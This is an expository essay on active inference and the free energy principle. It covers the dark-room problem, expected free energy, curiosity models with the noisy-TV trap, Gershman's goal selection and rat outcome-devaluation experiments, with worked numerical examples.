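Free energy is not quite the same as prediction error. If a model predicts a value with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance σ², the surprise of observing o is (o − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Surprise therefore grows with the square of the prediction error, weighted by the prediction's precision, 1/σ². Predictive coding, in which the brain passes prediction errors upwards, depends on more assumptions than this. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, lists several, including a hierarchical model, normally distributed beliefs and a brain that reduces free energy in small steps. He also points out that with no restriction on a system's beliefs,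 minimising free energy is just Bayesian inference.

### The dark room

An animal whose only aim was to minimise prediction error should apparently find a dark, silent, empty room, where its sensations would be perfectly predictable, and stay there until it starved. Animals don't do this, so either the theory is wrong or the argument is based on a misreading of it.

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, took the second view in a 2012 reply with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain that surprise depends on the animal's model. An animal whose model predicts that it will usually be fed and in the light would be very surprised to find itself starving in the dark, however monotonous the darkness.

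Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in the kitchen and 0.1 to being in the dark room. The surprise is then −ln 0.9 = 0.11 in the kitchen and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 in the dark room, so the animal goes to the kitchen. This answers the original argument, because the animal minimises surprise without seeking monotony. But if we swap the two probabilities, the same rule keeps the animal in the dark room, so only the probabilities determine where it goes.

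In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues that predictive coding has a serious problem explaining goals. He argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit how animals behave or require calculations that are too hard to carry out. The more general free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that is literally false of real systems.

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dispute in 2020. They worried that the standard answer is trivial, because it amounts to saying that animals leave dark, foodless corners because they predict that they won't stay there. Two groups replied, one appealing to optimistic predictions and the other to curiosity. Sun and Firestone objected in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that you will get what you want. One person might optimistically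 predict a feast with friends, and an ascetic a day of meditation alone. We have to know what each of them desires to tell which prediction is optimistic for whom, but the theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions.

The arithmetic supports them. If we start with a utility that is 2.20 higher for the kitchen than for the dark room, and make each probability proportional to e to the power of the utility, we get 0.9 and 0.1 again. We can turn any finite list of utilities into probabilities this way, and turn them back by taking logarithms. Gershman concludes that planning of this kind may be "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise" if theorists can choose the probabilities to match the utilities. Changing the notation is harmless, but it doesn't explain where the preference for the kitchen came from.

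### Evolved expectations and precision

Evolution is one source for the numbers. Animals that often starved or froze left fewer descendants, so later generations may have inherited models in which hunger and cold are improbable. For bodily needs this is a real explanation, because a physiologist can find out what temperature or blood sugar an animal needs without first watching what it chooses.

Expectations about the body don't explain many goals beyond keeping the body stable. Sun and Firestone imagine a Homeostatic Room, where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature perfect. The room meets every bodily expectation, but most people would still want to leave. The probabilities that are meant to supply goals also can't be ordinary forecasts. As Gershman notes, someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but that doesn't make lacking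 them desirable.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that people can learn goals as well as inherit them, and that a prediction's precision determines when it works as a goal. Suppose an animal predicts a body temperature of 37° but senses 35°. If the prediction and the sensory signal are equally precise, the animal will revise its estimate to 36°. If the prediction is a hundred times as precise as the signal, the estimate will fall only to 36.98°, and nearly all the error will remain until the animal warms itself up.

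Van de Cruys and colleagues use this to explain how goals change. Predictions can become more precise through repeated action, as with habits, or through the example of parents or friends. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations have temporarily become more precise than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may do badly, revise that expectation, and so lose a goal. They add that traditional explanations can be circular too, such as that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

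That last point is fair, since any theory should explain where goals come from. But precision helps only if we can measure it separately from the behaviour. If our only evidence that the striker's political expectations are more precise is that he refuses food, we have learned only that he refuses it. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention suitable experiments, in which changing how confidently people expected a placebo to relieve pain changed how well it worked. They are good evidence that confident predictions can affect the body, but the participants presumably already wanted pain relief.

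Precision also has to meet two conflicting requirements. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss Klein's argument about a thirsty person. Her prediction "When I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist revision, or she would learn from a long thirst that she doesn't drink. But it must change at once if she learns that the water is contaminated. She could add "unless the water is contaminated", but she would need a similar exception for every other reason not to drink. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she can keep her belief about thirst and just stop wanting that water.

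Predictions that people hope to prove wrong are even harder for the theory to explain. Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts that she will drink too much on a night out, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people acted to make their predictions come true, she should drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her. A defender of the theory could reply that she doesn't really predict it, or that she predicts she will either drink too much or prevent it. Sun and Firestone find the first reply implausible and the second hard to make precise, and neither seems to explain why someone who predicts that her candidate will lose would campaign for him anyway.

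### Expected free energy

More recent versions of active inference handle the night out easily, because they keep what the agent forecasts apart from what it prefers. They rank plans by expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

Here π is a plan, Q(s | π) is the agent's forecast if it follows the plan, and C is the preferred-outcome distribution. The first term, risk, is the distance between forecast and preference. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in a given state. Ambiguity is high if the same piece of cheese smells different from one moment to the next.

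Suppose the woman's preferred probability of drinking too much is 0.1. She forecasts a probability of 0.8 if she takes her bank card and 0.2 if she takes a little cash. The risk is 1.36 with the card and 0.04 with the cash, so her pessimistic forecast now gives her a reason to take precautions, and she leaves the card at home.

Junker and colleagues argue that the preferred outcomes in this version are desires under another name. They describe an agent that prefers to see red and explores an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Evidence like this should change a belief, but it need not change a desire. Theorists call both the expectation and the preference beliefs because both are probability distributions, but the two have different roles in the agent's decisions. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can either do without desires or explain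 the full range of action, but not both. That seems right, at least for the versions they examine.

### Whether curiosity is enough

In the other 2020 reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that leaving the dark room increases prediction error for a while but teaches the agent things that help it predict better later. An agent that minimises expected free energy is therefore drawn to informative places.

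Counting ambiguity would not be enough to make the agent leave the dark room, since a pitch-dark room looks the same every time and so has no ambiguity. The formula must also count what the agent expects to learn, and many versions subtract a term for this. Take the agent with the swapped numbers, which expects the dark room with probability 0.9 and the kitchen with probability 0.1. Going to the kitchen adds 2.20 to the total it minimises, so it will go only if the learning term is larger than that. Finding out which of nine equally likely possibilities is true would exactly cancel the addition, because ln 9 = 2.20. Once the agent knows the kitchen thoroughly, it has nothing more to learn there and returns to the dark room.

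Curiosity can thus explain why an agent explores, but not why it would stay in a familiar kitchen. Sun and Firestone make the same point with people who reread a favourite poem, and with a terminally ill patient who takes the trip of a lifetime with little time left to use what they learn. They also ask how long the long run is, since the answer could differ over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but expect it to yield testable predictions about, for example, eye movements. Curiosity may still have a larger role as a source of new goals, as it does in some models of learning.

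### Preferring a spread of outcomes

Expected free energy differs from expected utility in a way that a small example makes clear. Let an agent have preferred probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three outcomes that it can observe directly, so that there is no ambiguity. We can then rewrite the score as

$$G(\pi) = -\sum_s Q(s \mid \pi) \ln C(s) - H[Q(s \mid \pi)]$$

The sum is the expected log preference, which corresponds to expected utility. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the forecast.

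| Option | Expected log preference | Entropy | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first outcome for certain | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| An even chance of the first two | −0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| The three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected log preference takes the first outcome for certain. The active inference agent ranks the options in the opposite order because it is trying to match a distribution, and always getting its favourite outcome would not match it. Given only the first two options, it takes the even chance. If the third is available, it takes that, even though it includes a one in ten chance of the outcome it likes least.

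Schwartenbeck and colleagues consider this realistic. People like variety when they buy chocolate bars, which they value about equally, but much less when they buy cars. That is plausible for chocolate, though people could also like variety because they tire of one flavour. It is much less plausible that someone who expects some chance of illness, because people do fall ill, would choose a small chance of illness over none.

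No utilities attached to the three outcomes could produce the agent's choice. The second outcome for certain scores 0.92, so the agent prefers the even chance to either of its possible results, but the average of two utilities can't be higher than both. The agent violates the independence condition in the same way as the mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the sweet. We could restore a kind of reward by basing it on what the agent learns when it sees the result, because here the entropy equals the information gained. But that reward would depend on the odds as well as the result, and the agent would be collecting information it has no later use for.

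This agent's choice bears on whether behaviour can serve a goal without being either optimal or random. The agent systematically takes a gamble that is worse by its own log preferences, and it does so because of what it prefers. Its choice still minimises expected free energy, G, so the theory has replaced one optimum with another. In some versions, the agent gives up that optimum too and follows a soft-optimal policy, picking plans at random with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). Offered only the first two options in the table, such an agent would take the gamble 64% of the time and the certain outcome otherwise.

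### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two theories recommend the same actions. They start from a reward R for each state and turn it into preferences:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

This has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, but it assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of actions. As β grows, the preferred distribution concentrates on the states with the highest reward. If β = 1 gives the preferences 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then β = 10 gives about 0.90, 0.10 and almost 0. Getting the first outcome for certain now scores 0.10 and the even chance scores 0.52, so the agent takes the certain outcome. The agent switches between these two options at a β of about 6.2, where the first outcome becomes four times as probable as the second.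 But for any finite β, the agent would most prefer a gamble whose probabilities matched its preferences exactly.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit as β goes to infinity, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent prefers the one that leaves open the widest range of future states. The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward and how its actions change the world, and that it infers its present state exactly.

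A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions, and comparing only fixed sequences can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a mouse can go through door A or door B. Behind door A, a coin toss will decide whether the cheese goes on the left or the right, and the mouse will see where it is before having to turn. Behind door B, the mouse gets cheese with probability 0.8 whatever it does next. "A, then left" succeeds half the time, and so does "A, then right", so a mouse that compares fixed sequences chooses B. A mouse that realises it can look before turning chooses A and always gets the cheese.

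The standard scheme in active inference makes the first mouse's mistake, because it adds up the scores of whole sequences without accounting for what the agent would do after seeing more. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but that the guarantee doesn't extend to longer plans. In a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, the agent works out its best last action for each situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. In the limit, this maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In practice, sophisticated inference usually relies on approximate beliefs, so how much reward it earns depends on how good those approximations are.

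These theorems describe what an agent does once someone has given it a reward. They show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation if the designer builds the reward into the agent's preferences and makes those preferences extreme, but they don't derive the reward from prediction. When the preferences are less extreme, the two theories can disagree, as they do over the even chance. Da Costa and colleagues regard this disagreement as a possible advantage, since people also explore and keep their options open in experiments that instruct them to maximise reward.

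### Who chooses the preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves succeed. The agents did not know at first where each move would take them, and they learned over 200 attempts.

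Torresan and colleagues gave some agents hard preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others soft preferences, which gave more probability to squares nearer the goal. They also gave some agents a different preferred square for each step, marking out a route, and gave the others only the final goal. There were ten agents of each kind.

| Preferences | What happened |
|---|---|
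| Hard, step by step | Every agent succeeded on every attempt from the eighth on |
| Soft, step by step | Slower to learn, with occasional failures later on |
| Soft, final goal only | At the goal for 15% of all time steps |
| Hard, final goal only | At the goal for 14.2% of all time steps |

The two percentages are better than they look, because a perfect agent would have scored only 20%. Each attempt lasted five time steps, and an agent could arrive only at the last one. The difference between the two percentages is small, and with ten agents of each kind it is weak evidence that soft preferences are better. Step-by-step preferences had a much clearer advantage, but the agents with them learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents with only a final goal eventually found all six routes, so they might cope better if someone blocked one.

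The agents also wrongly rated routes that fail above routes that succeed. Suppose an agent gives the goal a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A route that it knows will reach the goal on the fourth move passes through three unwanted squares, each with a risk of 4.6, and ends with a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. On a route so unfamiliar that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on any square after each move, the risk is 1.9 per move, or 7.6 in total. The unfamiliar route scores better because a vague forecast is closer to the preferences than a definite forecast of being in the wrong place. The agents mostly succeeded anyway, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step.

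Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. Hard preferences correspond to a reward that comes only at the goal, while step-by-step preferences correspond to extra rewards along the way. Torresan and colleagues add that goal-directedness does not emerge from minimising free energy alone.

A theorist could avoid this conclusion if agents learned their preferences the same way they learn their forecasts. Junker and colleagues discuss an attempt at this by Noor Sajid and colleagues, in which agents come to prefer the outcomes they meet most often. They compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must like it. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.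 This direct test suggests that agents can't learn what is worth having by learning what usually happens.

### Whether the principle can fail

The free energy principle is more general than any of these models. Friston has written that any system that exists will appear to model and predict its exchange with its environment. According to Junker and colleagues, this may mean that every lasting system contains a mechanism that minimises free energy, or only that we can describe every such system as if it did. On the second reading, the principle applies to rocks and oil drops as well as people, and doesn't restrict what mechanisms they have.

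The second reading makes the principle very hard to refute. Suppose a leaf blows around a yard and spends 70% of its time in one corner. If we give it a preferred-outcome distribution of 0.7 for the corner and 0.3 for everywhere else, the distance between its actual and "preferred" distributions is exactly zero. We can do this for anything that keeps moving among the same states. As with the rewards we copied from a fixed policy, we learn nothing new from the copied numbers.

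Seth and colleagues accept that the principle is a framework and not a testable hypothesis, and say its value lies in the hypotheses it generates. Gershman separates the principle, which is mathematics and can't be wrong about the world, from theories that link it to particular brain processes. Sun and Firestone compare it to reinforcement in behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its past consequences. Nobody could refute reinforcement as a framework either, but researchers found it wasn't enough to explain the mind.

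The principle is too inclusive to be a criterion of purpose. If every lasting system satisfies it, it can't distinguish the mouse from the leaf. It becomes informative if we fix the preferences before looking at the behaviour, which Van de Cruys and colleagues say they do. They claim that once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, including how the organism acts and how it resolves conflicts between belief and desire. This claim has the merit of being falsifiable, but testing it would require a list of initial expectations that nobody had adjusted to fit the behaviour.

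Even a successful prediction would not settle which mechanism produced the behaviour, as with the *Portia* spiders. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, doubts that brains could run on error signals alone. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that your prediction was wrong, your brain may have to go through hundreds of guesses. If the signal is rich enough to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent that information directly, without making a prediction first. Klein accepts that prediction errors work well for some purposes, such as controlling movement and learning from reward. He argues against relying on them for everything, particularly when an animal needs an answer quickly, such as when a lion is approaching.

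Supporters of the principle can still distinguish kinds of purpose by how far ahead a system plans. A cup of tea cools to room temperature, which is its end state in a loose sense, but we can describe the cooling without supposing that the cup models what would happen if it acted differently. A person who takes a tablet for a fever does need such a model. On this proposal, only systems that represent the possible results of their own actions have full purpose. Evolution lacks it, as the tea does, because natural selection doesn't foresee anything. This keeps Mayr's distinction between purposeful individuals and historical processes, but bases it on planning instead of on his idea of a programme.

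Planning depth is useful to measure, and unlike the bare principle, it excludes the leaf. But it seems to measure how an agent pursues a goal more than whether it has one. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient plans very little but clearly tends towards food. Two agents that both plan ten steps ahead can have opposite preferences, so planning depth doesn't determine what the goal is.

### Intelligence as accurate prediction

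Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, suggest that biological intelligence is a form of accurate prediction, which lets an organism control its situation in an uncertain world. They think Legg and Hutter say too little about the body and its surroundings when they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

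Accuracy in their sense combines trueness and precision. Shots at a target are true if their average is near the bullseye and precise if they land close together. An animal's predictions are true if they are right on average and precise if they are specific. The prediction "There is food somewhere in this forest" may be true, but it is too vague to help a hungry animal much.

Poth and colleagues also require an animal to carry its predictions over to new situations. New Caledonian crows use tools to get food out of crevices, and in experiments they have bent a wire into a hook when they had no suitable tool. Food can be hidden but within a tool's reach in a tree, a rubbish bin or a laboratory, so the same pattern holds in all three. Prediction can also save energy. A rat in a Y-shaped maze at first explores both arms on foot. Once it knows the maze, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its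 hippocampus become active as if it were running ahead down one arm.

These are good reasons to think that prediction helps animals get what they need, but they don't show that prediction supplies the needs. Poth and colleagues describe an embodied version of the theory that starts by assuming that organisms have goals such as staying alive and reproducing, and they judge predictions by how much these help with survival. They also interpret the temperature set on a thermostat's dial as a prediction. That is a legitimate way to describe the control circuit, but the owner chose 20° because it is comfortable, not because the room was likely to be at 20° anyway.

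*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an If Anyone Builds It web page about AI, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will tend to make similar predictions, but two that are extremely good at steering through it may head for different places. For example, two mice with the same perfect knowledge of a maze will agree about where every corridor leads, but they will take different routes if one is looking for food and the other for its nest.

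## Models of how agents choose their own goals

A fixed reward function or preferred-outcome distribution can represent that one mouse wants food and another wants its nest, but it doesn't explain why. In most reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward before training begins. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Active inference doesn't explain these goals either, because the preferred outcomes in its working models function much like a hand-written reward, as Kiefer notes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025). Other models try to derive goals from the agent itself, using the state of its body, what it is learning, or errors in its expectations of reward.

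### Reward as a return to bodily set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's set points, the ideal levels of quantities such as glucose and temperature. If h* is the set point of a quantity and h its present level, the animal's drive is

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

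and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Here H lists the present levels and K lists what the outcome adds to each.

With m = n = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. A mouse that is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink that supplies 3 units of water lowers the drive to 3.16, for a reward of 1.84, while a meal that supplies 3 units of energy lowers it to 4, for a reward of 1. The mouse should therefore drink first. After that, the same meal would give a reward of 2.16, but a second drink would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −0.44. The mouse's immediate goal has changed from water to food, although the reward function is the same.

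Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1. If m and n were equal and the mouse lacked only food, a small meal would be worth as much to a slightly hungry mouse as to a starving one.

They also prove that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing, provided the animal discounts later rewards. For any route that ends at the set point, the terms rearrange to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

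The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the route with the smallest discounted total of later drives earns the most reward. With γ = 0.9, a mouse whose drive goes from 5 to 1 to 0 earns 4.9, while one that nearly starves first, going from 5 to 10 to 0, earns 4. Without discounting, both earn 5, because the second mouse gets back all the reward it lost when its drive rose.

As Keramati and Gutkin point out, behaviourists could define reward as whatever animals seek, which makes "animals seek reward" circular. Their own definition avoids this circularity because it is based on bodily needs, which we can measure independently of behaviour. But they need further assumptions to fit the data. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the reward depends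 on the benefit an animal estimates from taste and feel. This is plausible and also explains why animals like saccharin, which has no calories.

Their treatment of overeating is weaker. They add a constant to the reward for very tasty food, which makes a simulated animal eat past its set point. They cite evidence that such food releases a lot of dopamine, so we may be able to measure the constant independently. But if we set it by how much the animal overeats, the reward just assumes the behaviour it is meant to explain.

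The model also covers only part of what animals want. Keramati and Gutkin leave out novelty and social rewards, and accept that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young. Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room meets every bodily need, so the drive is zero and nothing, including leaving the room, could be rewarding.

### Curiosity and the noise trap

Curiosity could give an agent a reason to leave familiar places. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) looks back on work from 1990 in which the agent received a reward proportional to its own prediction error. This reward sends the agent to places it doesn't yet understand, which is often useful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the games,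 depending on how they encoded the screen. They also learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict, though an observer might well have concluded that they wanted to survive.

An agent that seeks prediction error runs into trouble when something stays unpredictable. Suppose a mouse can explore a maze or watch a screen that turns black or white at random. Once the mouse has learned the maze, its surprise there is zero. At the screen, even a perfect model gives each colour a probability of 1/2, so every look has a surprise of ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that seeks prediction error will therefore end up in front of the screen. Minimising prediction error has a similar problem, since a mouse that does so without any particular expectations of food or light will end up in the dark room.

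Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a nine-room maze and letting the agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

Schmidhuber's solution, from 1991, was to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. The simplest version is

$$r_t = e_t(\text{before learning}) - e_t(\text{after learning})$$

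where both errors concern the same observation. A dark room and a screen of white noise are then equally boring, since the agent can't get any better at predicting either. A later version rewards information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. Imagine tossing one coin that you know to be fair and another that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Either result has a surprise of 0.69. The fair coin teaches you nothing, so its information gain is 0, while the trick coin tells you which kind it is, for a gain of 0.69.

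Learning progress is harder to measure than to define. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 900 squares in which half the squares always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable squares:

| What the agent received reward for | Remaining error |
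|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true amount of noise | 1.74 |

Guessing 1/2 for every pixel gives an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07, so the agent that sought error had learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent that sought improvement escaped the trap but still did worse than random movement, which works well in a grid without walls. A single noisy observation gives a poor estimate of how much error more learning would remove. Bhaskara and Wang's own agent learns to estimate this with a second network that predicts how much error will remain on each square.

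*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the agent compares its present error with a single earlier error, its reward can be negative even when it has learned something. Under certain assumptions about the noise, comparing with the expected earlier error prevents this. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) disputes the basic formula. It proposes rewarding the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls, and calls for experiments to find out which version people use. There is already some evidence that people follow learning progress of some kind, including a free-choice experiment in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021).

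Kiefer discusses two alternatives that don't depend on learning, empowerment and maximum occupancy. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later. A mouse at a crossroads with four exits to recognisably different places has an empowerment of ln 4 = 1.39, compared with zero for a mouse in a trap where every action has the same result. Maximum occupancy rewards an agent for taking as wide a range of paths through actions and situations as possible. Food is valuable to such an agent because starving would leave it no more paths to take. Kiefer argues that these agents seem goal-directed only because the way the model separates actions from states already contains something like a survival instinct.

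### Choosing goals by expected reward prediction error

None of these models has the agent adopt a particular goal, such as reaching the end of a certain tunnel, and pursue it until it succeeds. Gershman models this in *Subjective functions* by adding a second level of choice. At the lower level the agent pursues one goal, with a reward of 1 for being in the goal state. At the upper level it decides which goal that should be. If it simply picked the goal with the highest value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could already reach. Gershman instead proposes that it pick the goal with the highest expected sum of reward prediction errors:

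$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\big]$$

Most of this sum cancels. If V̂ is the agent's present estimate of value, the first two terms are

$$\delta_0 = r_0 + \gamma \hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0), \qquad \gamma\delta_1 = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat V(s_2) - \gamma \hat V(s_1)$$

The estimate for s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later estimate. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

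$$U_g(s_0) = V_g(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0)$$

So the expected prediction error is the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it. (The estimate has to stay fixed, or nearly so, while we add up the errors.)

In this example, a mouse is choosing where to go. The last column is for a modified rule that weights value by 0.2 and expected prediction error by 0.8.

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error | Mixed score |
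|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnel, before learning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| New tunnel, after learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Familiar nest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shelf it can't reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner it overrates | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.28 |

The mouse in Gershman's model chooses the tunnel because the tunnel is better than it expects, whereas a mouse that maximised value would always go to the nest. As Gershman's mouse makes the trip, its estimate rises from 0.3 towards 0.8, and it becomes less inclined to choose the tunnel, even though the end of the tunnel is as valuable as before. Under the pure rule, the mouse would then be indifferent between the tunnel, the nest and the shelf, which seems wrong. Under the mixed rule, which Gershman also proposes, it would return to the nest until something new turned up.

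This rule also avoids the noise trap. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Once the mouse expects 0.5, its prediction errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they average zero. If the mouse instead sought large errors, whether positive or negative, the lever would attract it forever, and so would the disappointing corner.

Gershman's agent looks for outcomes that are better than it expected, which is almost the opposite of minimising sensory prediction error. A curious active inference agent might seek out an unexpected puff of air in the face because it may be informative, but the puff gives Gershman's agent a negative error. Gershman's agent chooses goals that will produce positive errors, and learning then removes those errors by correcting its estimates, so minimising prediction error describes how the agent learns rather than how it chooses goals.

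The most serious difficulty is that the mouse doesn't know the tunnel's true value. If it knew that the tunnel was worth 0.8, it would presumably correct its estimate and lose interest before setting out. It has to predict that the tunnel will be better than expected without knowing how much better. Perhaps it could learn which kinds of goals tend to exceed its estimates, as Bhaskara and Wang's second network learns which squares are noisy. Gershman says that the model is not yet a practical algorithm, and leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

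Gershman finds support for the model in experiments with pigeons and children and in reports of happiness. He also mentions Bruce Masters, who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Masters is a good example of someone pursuing an arbitrary goal efficiently, but it is less clear that expected prediction error explains his behavior, since the forty-thousandth pub can hardly have been much better than he expected. We could say that his goal was the record rather than the pubs, but we would need a reason to say so other than his persistence.

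### What the models take as given

A model can leave its starting points unexplained without being circular, but it is circular if we have to infer them from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Models that start from bodily set points avoid this problem best. Curiosity models start from an error measure and a learning algorithm, which together determine what an agent will find interesting. We can look these up for an artificial agent, but we usually have to infer them for an animal.

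Gershman's model assumes more: a set of possible goals, a reward for reaching whichever one the agent picks, its initial estimates, a learning rate and the weight on value. The learning rate matters because an agent that never corrected its estimate of 0.3 would always find the tunnel attractive. Gershman replies that slow learning also lowers the value the agent obtains, which the mixed rule penalizes.

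The set of goals is harder to explain. Gershman treats goals as states of the environment, so the environment must already be divided into states. Amir and colleagues argue that this division depends on the agent's goals. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if you also want coffee, you need to distinguish the routes that pass a café. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences. This definition helps explain how goals shape the way an agent represents the world, but not where the preferences come from.

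Gershman's agent also never chooses its rule for choosing goals. Gershman notes that we can rewrite the two levels as a single task by including the agent's internal state in the description of the situation, so formally the agent still maximises one fixed quantity. The model adds an account of how the agent adopts and drops particular goals while that quantity stays the same.

### What a simulation can show

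A simulation can show whether a rule is sufficient to produce a certain behaviour. In the noise trap, the agents sought prediction error as designed but failed to learn, which shows that the rule was not sufficient for learning. A successful simulation is weaker evidence about real animals, because different rules can produce the same choices.

In *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, Konaka and Naoki (2023) simulate an agent that chooses between two options. It scores each by its expected reward plus c times its expected information gain, where c is the strength of curiosity, and usually picks the higher score. When the left option never gave a reward and the right one did half the time, an agent seeking only reward and one seeking only information both preferred the right option. When the left option gave a reward half the time and the right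 one always did, the reward seeker still preferred the right option, but the information seeker preferred the left, where it couldn't predict the result.

Konaka and Naoki then fitted the model to a real rat's choices and found that c was negative, meaning that the rat preferred the option it was more certain about. This is evidence against the assumption that information always attracts animals, at least in a task like this one. But Konaka and Naoki let c change over time, so their model can fit many patterns of choice. The evidence would be stronger if the value of c from one set of trials predicted the rat's choices in another.

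## Experiments on goal pursuit in animals and people

Someone watching a rat has to infer its goal, whereas the designer of a simulated agent knows what rule the agent follows. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing in order to get the food, or it may press only because food followed its earlier presses, without any information about what pressing produces. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an action is intentional only if it depends on both a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will produce it. Experimenters can test for the desire and the belief by changing one at a time.

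### Testing for a desire and a belief

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the animal stop wanting the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. After some rats had eaten the pellets, they injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Other rats also became ill, but not when they ate the pellets. When the rats next had access to the lever, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed it less.

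The lever produces nothing during this test. If it still produced pellets, a rat could press, taste something disgusting and gradually stop, without ever having known what the lever would produce. To press less when no pellets come, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing produces these pellets, and that they are now disgusting.

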